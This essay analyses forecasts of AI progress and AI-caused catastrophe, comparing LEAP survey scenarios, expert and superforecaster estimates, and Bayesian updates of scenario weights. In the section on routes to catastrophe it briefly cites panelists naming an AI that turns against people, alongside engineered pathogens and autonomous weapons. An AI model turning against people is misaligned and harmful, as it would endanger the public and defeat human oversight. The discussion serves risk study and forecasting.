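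For late 2026, a range of roughly 1.1× to 2× covers most of the evidence. The upper end is a little above the AI Futures Project's 1.7×, and the lower end is close to nostalgebraist's view that the change has little to do with AI. METR's figure of 1.4× for all developers falls in between. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3×.

Even a modest acceleration has a large effect over four years. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3× a year, effective compute grows 9× a year, or 6,561-fold in four years. A constant 1.5× acceleration would raise yearly growth to 9^1.5, or 27×, and the four-year total to 531,441-fold. That increase moves a path from the middle of the previous section's table most of the way to its top corner.

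The historical rates must come from a period before AI did much of the research. Multiplying the pace at which Anthropic's models improved in 2026 by 1.7 would count AI's help twice, because that pace already includes it.

The acceleration doesn't have to stay constant either. A forecaster should let it grow if they expect λ to exceed β, and let it level off or shrink if they expect experimental compute to run short. It also makes sense to assume less acceleration on paths where compute grows slowly, because AI researchers with few chips can't test many ideas.

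Under LEAP's rules, fast progress at a single company could be enough for the rapid scenario. But METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms without getting better at much else. In that case, software and mathematics could reach the rapid scenario's level while robots still struggled with household chores.

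## Giving each scenario a probability

In LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, experts forecast how the panel itself would vote in December 2030. Their average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. A forecast of the vote is different from the probability of each scenario, which a forecaster needs in order to combine the risk estimates from the three scenarios. Murphy and colleagues at first presented the answers as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would best match the rapid scenario.

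### An expected vote isn't a probability

Someone who answers 23% predicts that 23 in every 100 panelists will choose rapid as the best match for AI progress. This is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance, just as expecting a candidate to get 55% of the vote is different from giving her a 55% chance of winning. If the polls are reliable, her chance of winning might be 90%.

Two panelists can hold very different views about 2030 without their answers showing it. Suppose both write 30% for slow progress. One is almost sure that slow will get about 30% of the vote and moderate nearly all the rest, so she gives slow almost no chance of getting the most votes. The other thinks a share near 30% is only slightly more likely than not, and that slow could well get 60%.

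Yarrow, who also criticised the slow scenario, noticed this problem, and titotal, another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked out how much it could matter. Let p be the probability that progress really is rapid, a the share of panelists who would choose rapid if so, and b the share who would choose it even if progress were slower. The expected vote for rapid is then

V = p × a + (1 − p) × b

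In titotal's example, with the figures rounded, a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to think it happened even if it didn't. She therefore expects 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or 35%, of the panel to vote for rapid progress. So she should write 35% on the survey, although her probability is 23%.

The same equation works backwards. If the whole panel shared one view of how people would vote, LEAP's 23% could stand for any of these probabilities:

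| Would choose rapid if progress is rapid | Would choose rapid if it isn't | Implied probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 85% | 10% | 17% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

The expected vote equals the probability only if every panelist votes correctly or the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores this question by squared error, which rewards panelists for giving the average of the possible vote shares, 35% in titotal's example. If the institute used absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the vote share in the more likely of the two worlds. titotal doubted that many people would work this out during a survey, after reading three and a half pages of question and scenario descriptions. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said that he had answered as if the question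 were about probabilities. The 23% is probably a mixture of expected vote shares and ordinary probabilities, in unknown proportions.

### The case for asking about votes

Murphy and his co-author Ezra Karger asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. The institute can count votes, so it can reward accurate forecasts. Murphy called this "intersubjective resolution", which means settling a question by what a group of people will say about it. Karger added that it separates a panelist's own bias from the panel's view. He imagined a man called Bob who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Other people could still learn something about AI from Bob's forecast of the panel's votes, even though they would learn nothing about it from his own vote.

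titotal accepted that scoring matters but didn't think one question could separate the two things. If Bob expects half the panel to choose rapid, he may think rapid progress has an even chance and the panel will judge it correctly. Or he may think panelists will vote more or less at random.

Karger also argued that the mistake hardly affected the report's five main findings, each of which had other supporting evidence. titotal agreed, because the problem concerned one question out of 18. But that question is the most important one for combining LEAP's risk estimates, because it is the only one about these scenarios.

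The institute corrected the report and its online announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, within weeks. The announcement now reports that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it doesn't show what panelists thought they were answering.

titotal suggested asking panelists directly for the probability of each scenario, even though nobody can score the answers objectively. Follow-up questions would ask how likely each scenario is to get the most votes, and what share of the panel would agree if progress really were rapid. The institute could score those. If it also asked what share would choose rapid when progress wasn't rapid, it could calculate p from each panelist's expected vote and compare it with the probability they gave directly. A large gap would suggest that the panelist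 had misread something.

A forecaster working alone can skip the votes and use their own reading of the text to estimate the probability that each description will be the best match.

### What changed by the eighth wave

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists when a rapid-progress world would arrive and what would enable or block AGI by 2040. Its summary of that wave omits both sets of answers but gives the panel's dates for AGI. This time the institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists, which avoids the confusion over vote shares.

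The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 25% gives a 20% chance of agreed AGI by 2039, though this is approximate because a product of medians isn't itself a median.

That is hard to reconcile with a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. AI in the rapid scenario beats every human freelancer at software and every human at paralegal and administrative work, which is most of what LEAP's definition of AGI requires. Yet the experts' median probability of AGI by 2039 was below 23%. Part of the explanation is that the 23% is a mean, which a confident minority can pull up, while the AGI figures are medians. It is also easier for the rapid scenario to be the "best matching" one than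 for AI to outperform strong professionals in every desk job. And if panelists expected some colleagues to choose the rapid scenario by mistake, they would have forecast more votes for it. All three points suggest that the typical expert gave the rapid scenario, as written, a probability below 23%.

Views had shifted slightly towards a larger impact since the summer of 2025. On a scale of AI's effect on society by 2040, 53% of experts chose "technology of the century" as the most likely outcome, up from 38%. The superforecasters' most common choice also rose to that level, from "technology of the decade", such as the credit card. Of the people who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than a point, and 11% moved down by more than a point.

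The Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of the ninth and tenth waves include no new vote shares, so the 23% and 28% figures still predate all AI developments in 2026.

### The forecasters' record

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of performing at gold-medal level by 2025 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. The experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups also underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; and QuaLITY, which tests the comprehension of long passages.

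A single surprise wouldn't prove much, because events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. Four surprises in the same direction are more worrying, although they aren't independent errors, since the same boom in language models raised all the scores.

LEAP's panelists have made similar mistakes. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%. Todd, who is on the panel, reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. Todd puts the top score at 53% by the end of 2025.

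The eighth wave's forecasts became outdated even faster. Panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that METR would find AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

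Readers of AI Digest, a website about AI progress, did better. AI Digest asked them for predictions about 2025, and Epoch AI compared the answers of 421 people with what happened.

| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
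| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something like human extinction. Their forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern.

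They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during the year, and it did. That outcome alone doesn't make a 30% forecast wrong, but their written reasons suggest a misjudgement, because many didn't expect AI to give much help to people with little training in those fields.

Todd looked at a wider range of forecasts over 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and AI seems to have solved another in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this only a 7% chance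 of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that assuming their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have worked well. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. If we treat that as a two-year prediction and assume it takes one to three times as long, it would come true between early 2027 and early 2031. LEAP's deadline falls near the end of that range. But Todd based his rule on short predictions, and it may not hold for longer ones.

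Todd also explains why his own forecasts were too low. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, when on a log scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

His review is informal, and it relies heavily on digital benchmarks and revenue, where AI has done best. Three of his five formal LEAP forecasts fell within the range he had given. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

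### What a missed benchmark shows

If panelists underestimated AI in mathematics and coding in 2025, they probably gave too little weight to rapid progress in those fields. They may have repeated the mistake in 2026, judging by how soon Mythos nearly reached their year-end forecast. These errors would be weaker evidence that they underestimated the probability of the rapid scenario as a whole.

Benchmarks mostly consist of tidy tasks with answers that a computer can check, while LEAP's scenarios include novels, customer complaints and plumbing. People who agree about benchmarks can also disagree about what they imply. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland had a median AGI date of around 2031, while Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.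 In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as people who gave later dates. A year of benchmark scores therefore didn't show which group had the better long-term forecast.

Mathematics offers some evidence on the other side. Todd had expected that producing new insights would be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers. But within a year of nearing the top of FrontierMath, AI was apparently solving problems that nobody had solved before. In at least this case, a benchmark was a better guide to original work than a well-informed sceptic about benchmarks would have guessed.

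Revenue is some evidence that AI is useful outside tests, because customers are paying for it. But revenue also reflects how widely AI has been adopted, which LEAP's scenarios leave out.

### Late-2026 systems against the scenarios

This table compares AI progress so far with LEAP's descriptions, row by row. The last column is a judgement, and several of its entries could reasonably differ by one step.

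| | Evidence by late 2026 | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI claims solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems | Well beyond slow in mathematics; less clear elsewhere |
| Software | 80% success on METR's tasks of about 3 hours, in May | Past slow, short of moderate |
| Creative work | No widely accepted test for a publishable novel | Slow, possibly moderate |
| Office work | 72.6% on simple computer tasks at the end of 2025 | Around slow |
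| Driving | No company has shown a car that can drive anywhere a human can | Slow |
| Household robots | No general household robot; forecasts for one fall in the 2030s | Slow at best |
| Factory robots | Long-established automation of precise, repetitive jobs | Slow |

In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves hard problems in new ways. This is no longer true of mathematics, even if a good part of OpenAI's results fail when checked. A panelist could argue that mathematics already looks like the rapid scenario, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks. But the rapid scenario also includes laboratory work, such as designing solar cells and cancer cures, where testing a good idea still takes months of experiments.

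In software, the slow scenario requires success on about half of the freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours. Mythos completed 80% of tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours, and recent models complete half of tasks several times longer than those they complete 80% of the time. So Mythos could probably already complete half of 8-hour tasks, at least when they are as tidy as METR's. The moderate scenario requires success on almost all jobs of up to 40 hours. Going from 3.1 hours to 40 takes 3.7 doublings. If the length doubled only every seven months, that would take 26 months from May 2026, or until the middle of 2028. "Almost all" is stricter than 80%, but there would be two and a half years left to improve from one to the other.

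The office-work row has the oldest evidence. OSWorld's tasks include adding page numbers to a document and duplicating slides, and an assistant who failed more than a quarter of them wouldn't count as competent. Models have improved a good deal since the end of 2025, so AI may now meet the slow description and part of the moderate one.

Robots are clearly behind. The slow scenario's example of factory robots is machines that handle silicon wafers in chip plants, which chipmakers were using long before LEAP existed. Household robots haven't met even a target that easy. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst with a record of optimism about robots, expected a general-purpose humanoid for household chores to take about another decade, until around 2035, though the slow scenario requires less than that.

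If the panel voted in late 2026, most of the rows would fit the slow scenario best, while software and mathematics would be closer to the moderate scenario or beyond it. The actual vote is four years away, however, so a forecaster has to judge whether the other rows will follow mathematics and software or stay behind them.

### Updating the weights

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to update the weights with this evidence. They multiply each scenario's old weight by the likelihood of the evidence, which is how probable the evidence would be if the world were heading for that scenario. They then divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the new weights add up to 100%.

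LEAP's 28%, 49% and 23% can serve as the old weights, treated as probabilities despite the problem with the question. They date from the summer of 2025, so only later evidence should change them. The evidence used here is the unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics and software, and the lack of similar progress in household robots. All the likelihoods below are illustrative.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
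|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Likelihood of the progress in mathematics and software | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood of the lack of progress in robots | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.0252 | 0.1176 | 0.0828 |
| New weight | 11% | 52% | 37% |

The three products add up to 0.2256, so the new weight for the rapid scenario is 0.0828 / 0.2256, or 37%. With the software evidence alone, it would have been 44%. The lack of capable household robots lowers the weight only a little because, with four years to go, a forecaster wouldn't expect to see them yet even in a world heading for rapid progress.

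Only the ratios between the likelihoods affect the weights, so using 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06 for software would produce the same weights. Different ratios can change the weights a lot. Someone who thinks that mathematics and software provide little evidence about the other rows might choose 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which would give rapid a weight of 25%, barely above its starting value.

The result also depends on the old weights. If the experts' 23% stood for a probability of about 10%, with 30% for slow progress and 60% for moderate, the original likelihoods would give rapid progress a probability of 17%.

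The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence several times. FrontierMath scores, coding scores and METR's task lengths have all risen largely because of the same improvements in language models. A forecaster who entered them as three separate rows, each with likelihoods of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, would give rapid progress a 73% probability. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration also rests mainly on benchmark scores, so it justifies at most a small further adjustment.

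## Estimating catastrophe within each scenario

LEAP's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely a catastrophe is from any cause, and how likely AI is to directly cause one. The table shows the median answers for an AI catastrophe. The rows without a scenario come from *Bloomberg*, insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

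| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no scenario | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The institute says risk is "roughly 5x" higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the rapid figure is 12.5 times the slow one. insider.gr reports that both groups' estimates roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress. This increase is smaller because it is measured against estimates that assume no scenario. The experts' estimates for 2100 fit it, at 5% with no scenario and 10% under rapid progress. Doubling the superforecasters' 2.4% would put their rapid-progress estimate for 2100 at about 5%, half the experts' figure.

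The institute's summary has no catastrophe estimates for the moderate scenario or from the public. It also doesn't show how much the experts' answers varied, and answers on this subject can vary widely. In an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The worried participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Given how that group was chosen, LEAP's experts are probably closer together, but the medians alone can't show whether most of them are near 10% or split between very low and very high estimates.

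### Risk per year

The estimates for the three dates are cumulative, so a catastrophe in 2029 would count towards all of them. Subtracting each estimate from the next gives the risk between the two dates, and dividing that by the number of years gives an average yearly risk.

| | Slow | Rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% a year | 0.22% a year | 12.5 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% a year | 0.20% a year | 4.3 |
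| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% a year | 0.10% a year | 5 |

These figures are approximate, since the difference between two medians isn't the median of the differences.

The ratio is highest before 2030 partly because of how the scenarios are defined. The rapid scenario requires AI to be extremely capable by the end of 2030, so some dangerous systems would probably exist before then. The slow scenario excludes such systems until the end of 2030 but doesn't limit progress afterwards, so AI could catch up.

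The gap in the later periods is more surprising. Even after 2050, the median yearly risk in the slow scenario is only a fifth of that in the rapid one. If slow progress only postponed the same dangers by ten or twenty years, the slow scenario's yearly risk would eventually rise to the rapid scenario's level. The typical expert therefore seems to believe either that AI progress that is slow until 2030 will stay slow for decades, or that more time to prepare will make the world permanently safer. A forecaster who believes neither should put the slow scenario's risk by 2100 above 2%.

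### Time to adapt, and warnings

Panelists agreed that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt, but only the more optimistic expected early AI disasters to lead to mandatory protections in time. The forecasts for smaller disasters show how much depends on this disagreement. Experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, although they were less worried about a catastrophe, and the public gave 35%. Any catastrophe would also count as one of these events, so dividing the catastrophe estimate by the estimate for the smaller event gives the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 if at least one such event happens by then. That chance is about 1 in 31 for the experts and 1 in 80 for the superforecasters. Both groups think AI will probably do serious harm, but superforecasters are more confident that the harm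 will stay limited.

These smaller events can serve as useful warnings only if they come early enough. Assuming one happens, both groups gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Since the experts gave a 62% chance that one would happen at all, their implied chance of one by 2031 is only about 16% (0.62 × 0.25). The chance is presumably higher if progress is rapid, but AI could still become capable of causing a catastrophe before it had caused any disaster large enough to change policy.

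The smaller events that serve as warnings could also have different causes from a catastrophe. Panelists most often expected these events to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. When they explained how AI could kill a tenth of humanity, they named engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation and an AI that turns against people, according to insider.gr. A long blackout would give governments reason to regulate AI in power grids, but it wouldn't necessarily lead them to screen buyers of synthetic DNA.

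Governments may act without waiting for a disaster, though. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Panelists who expected early restrictions cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and the new enforcement powers that the EU would gain in August 2026. Others argued that companies' voluntary restraint replaces government action, and that governments usually regulate a technology's use rather than its release.

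Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count for the survey question because Anthropic had already released the models. It is still some evidence for the optimists, since the government acted without a disaster close to catastrophic scale.

### AI's share of the total risk

In the rapid scenario, the median expert forecast was a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. The institute also calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk. The median ratio was about 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

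Subtracting AI risk from total risk suggests that the risk from other causes hardly depends on AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI risk is 2% and makes up 30% of the total, so the total is about 6.7% and other causes account for 4.7%. In the rapid scenario, the total is 15% and AI accounts for 10%, which leaves 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, with no scenario specified, the experts put the risk from any cause at 10% by 2100. Subtracting their 5% for AI again leaves 5%. These are rough figures calculated from medians.

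A non-AI risk of about 5% is also plausible given the historical record. The Black Death is probably the only event in the past thousand years that killed a tenth of humanity within about five years. At that rate, the chance of another such event by 2100 would be about 7%. Medicine has improved since the 14th century, but nuclear weapons now exist, so the past rate is only a rough guide.

The split between AI and other causes depends on what each panelist counts as caused by AI. If a general starts a nuclear war after bad advice from an AI system, one panelist might blame the AI and another the general. Panelists who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share thought the other dangers were substantial on their own. One participant quoted by insider.gr thought the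 most plausible routes to so many deaths would involve human decisions, even if AI played a supporting role.

The experts' estimate of the total risk of catastrophe more than doubles between the scenarios, from about 6.7% in the slow one to 15% in the rapid one. Some of the increase in AI risk may be relabelling, because when AI is everywhere, people may attribute a war or a pandemic to AI that they would otherwise have attributed to something else. But relabelling can't raise the total, so most of the increase in AI risk must be risk that the experts think wouldn't otherwise exist.

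### Other outcomes

The effect of rapid progress differs greatly from one outcome to another. The table adds forecasts from the tenth wave, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked mainly about benefits. The first three rows are the median expert's forecasts, and the last row describes most groups of forecasters.

| | Slow | Rapid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 times as likely |
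| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% higher |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 | 70% lower |
| Average life satisfaction worldwide in 2040, from 0 to 10 | About 5.5 | About 5.5 | Almost none |

The risk of catastrophe may depend so strongly on the pace of AI progress because a catastrophe requires several steps. Somebody has to have a dangerous capability, use it, get past the defences, and do damage that spreads across the world. If rapid progress made each of these four steps 1.5 times as likely, catastrophe would become about 5 times as likely (1.5⁴). Fraud requires fewer steps, and criminals already commit plenty of it without advanced AI.

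The cybercrime forecasts are also the easiest to compare with a trend. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. At that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The experts' median for the rapid scenario is lower, at $70 billion, although they gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. They must therefore expect cybercrime growth to slow even if AI progress is rapid. This is hard to reconcile with their explanations. Many expected deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages to increase losses, and those who forecast high losses thought AI helps attackers more than defenders.

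Even for 2026, the median forecasts differed between the scenarios, at $25 billion for slow progress and $31 billion for rapid. AI systems built in 2029 can't increase fraud in 2026, so panelists probably reasoned that if AI is going to progress rapidly by 2030, it must already be improving quickly. This is one way a conditional forecast can show a difference that the condition didn't cause.

Experts in the survey also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are now classed as authoritarian in the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Without a scenario, the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. Given rapid progress, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance of at least four, which would mean two of today's eight largest democracies had become authoritarian, and a 5% chance of at least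 five. Those who expected higher numbers argued that rapid AI progress improves the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. The forecasts with and without rapid progress can't be compared as a ratio, as they can for catastrophe, because the one without a scenario is for the most likely range of outcomes and the 25% is for an unusually bad outcome. The typical expert could expect two authoritarian states in both cases and still think that rapid progress makes four much more likely.

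### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used nearly the same definition of an AI catastrophe as LEAP. Its median estimates for 2100 were 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI specialists. The superforecasters' estimate is close to LEAP's 2.4%, but the specialists' is more than twice the 5% that LEAP's experts gave in 2026. It would be surprising if specialists had become less worried, since AI improved enormously between the two surveys. The gap may instead reflect who was surveyed, because only 30 specialists answered the tournament's question, and they were different people from LEAP's experts and were recruited differently.

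Afterwards, the organisers asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming advanced AI arrives by 2070. They used two definitions of advanced AI. AGI meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly. Transformative AI counted as having arrived in a year when the world economy grew to at least 15% above its previous peak. The answers came from 78 superforecasters and just over 20 specialists.

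| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes it, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' estimate rose more than fourfold in both cases. The similarity to LEAP's fivefold increase is mostly a coincidence. The tournament compared forecasts that assumed advanced AI with forecasts that made no assumption, and a similar comparison in LEAP gave only a doubling. Extinction is also much harder to cause than the death of a tenth of humanity, the outcome in LEAP. The first row uses the tournament's definition of extinction, a population below 5,000, while the later questions didn't define it further.

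The superforecasters' answers are also somewhat hard to reconcile. Their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was only 3.75%. Multiplying that by 1% gives 0.0375%, a sixth of their overall 0.225%. The other five sixths would have to come from worlds without transformative AI by 2070. That is possible if dangerous AI arrives between 2070 and 2100, or if AI can kill everyone without first speeding up the economy. But it is strange to expect most of the danger in worlds where AI has had less effect.

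To reward good forecasts of events that nobody could check for decades, the tournament also asked participants to predict each other's answers and paid those who did so accurately, a method called reciprocal scoring. The participants who were best at this gave lower estimates of risk. Among specialists in the top fifth, the median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, compared with 12% for all specialists.

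This might mean that better forecasters are less worried, but superforecasters got higher scores because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Specialists who scored well could simply have known how superforecasters think. The result is a weak reason to lower an estimate, but it doesn't justify changing the ratio between slow and rapid progress.

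### Forecasts from AI models

The institute's automated forecasts are higher than the estimates the experts gave without a scenario. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast from four AI models was a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

For a conditional forecast, each model first predicted the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index six months later, in March 2027. It then assumed that the score would be at the 75th percentile of its prediction, somewhat higher than it expected. This assumption raised the models' estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. The experts' factor was much larger, at 12.5, but their scenarios also differed much more, from a capable assistant to a machine that rivals the best humans at everything.

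The models' estimates for 2050 also varied widely, from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. This fivefold gap is as large as the one between the experts' estimates for the slow and rapid scenarios. The four models presumably learned from many of the same published forecasts, so their median is less independent of human opinion than it appears.

### A study with a lower threshold

The MIT study of 272 experts used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. According to MIT FutureTech, the researchers asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk between 2025 and 2030. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, and the researchers averaged the results.

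LEAP's threshold for a catastrophe is about 800 times the study's million deaths. The study also counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, while LEAP doesn't count financial losses of any size. Headlines can easily obscure this difference. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a 20% chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions", but an outcome that killed nobody could also count if the financial losses were large enough.

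The study's scenarios differ in how people respond to AI. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The number of risks that experts give more than a 10% chance of catastrophe falls from 18 of the 24 in the first scenario to five in the second. Those five include dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power. This is useful evidence about what experts think precautions can achieve, but both scenarios leave the speed of AI progress open, so neither corresponds to slow or rapid progress in LEAP.

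LEAP's closest question is the one about smaller disasters, which also has a $100 billion threshold. The forecasts imply a 16% chance for 2031, covering all AI-driven events of that size, with a death threshold of only 50. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's results, 18 risks each reach about 10% for 2030, at a much higher death toll. Treating those risks as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but they aren't independent, because one cyberattack could count under several headings, and the study also includes slow harms, such as inequality, that wouldn't qualify as events. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the question format affects the answers. An expert who has to spread 100 points over five levels may put a few on the worst one just to acknowledge that it's possible. Even one point, or 1%, is more than ten times the 0.08% that LEAP's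 median expert gave for a catastrophe by 2030 in the slow scenario.

### Very small probabilities

People rarely have to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance, and their estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the experiment Yarrow cited, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when researchers asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave examples of unlikely events, such as lightning strikes. Because they made both changes at once, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

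The answer format and the examples could both plausibly affect estimates. On a scale from 0% to 100%, 1% looks like almost nothing, and someone who wants to express "very unlikely" may not think of typing 0.0001%. When respondents answer in the form "1 in some number", they can easily write a large number. The examples also give them something to compare with, so a person who thinks extinction is less likely than a lightning strike has to pick a very large number.

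The respondents were members of the public. LEAP's experts and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, so they are probably less affected, though the experiment can't show by how much. Murphy has said that LEAP tests how question wording and format change its results, and that the institute will publish more about these tests.

If a format multiplies the slow and rapid estimates by the same factor, their ratio stays the same. For example, if everyone's estimates were ten times too high, the true figures would be 0.2% and 1%, and rapid progress would still be five times as dangerous. Rounding, however, can change the ratio. The experts' medians for 2050 and 2100 are all 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%, which suggests that many people choose from a short list of round numbers. Such a forecaster might write 2% for anything between 1.5% and 3.5%, and 10% for anything between 7.5% and 15%, so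 the ratio they actually believe could be anywhere from about 2 to 10.

The ratio for 2030 is even more sensitive to small changes in the estimates. The median expert's estimate for the slow scenario was 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. An estimate of 1 in 500 would have lowered the ratio from 12.5 to 5, and few people could explain why one estimate was better than the other.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes the broader objection that people tend to trust probabilities because these usually come from a tested method, while estimates of existential risk from AI may be only guesses. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote it, advises LEAP and considers the project extremely valuable, so he isn't against forecasting AI in general. LEAP's catastrophe question concerns a less extreme outcome than extinction, but the forecasts have the same weakness, because nobody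 has a validated model of how AI could kill 800 million people. The objection is convincing about the exact figures, but less so about the reasons behind them, which other people can examine and dispute.

### Breaking the estimate into steps

Estimating each step of a particular route to catastrophe can make such a judgement easier to examine. The example below does this for an engineered pandemic by 2050, using invented numbers. Each probability is conditional on the previous steps having happened.

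| | Slow | Rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI can give decisive help in making a pathogen that could kill a tenth of humanity | 50% | 90% |
| A capable group tries to make one with that help | 10% | 15% |
| The group succeeds and releases it | 20% | 40% |
| Defences fail and a tenth of humanity dies | 10% | 10% |
| All four | 0.1% | 0.54% |

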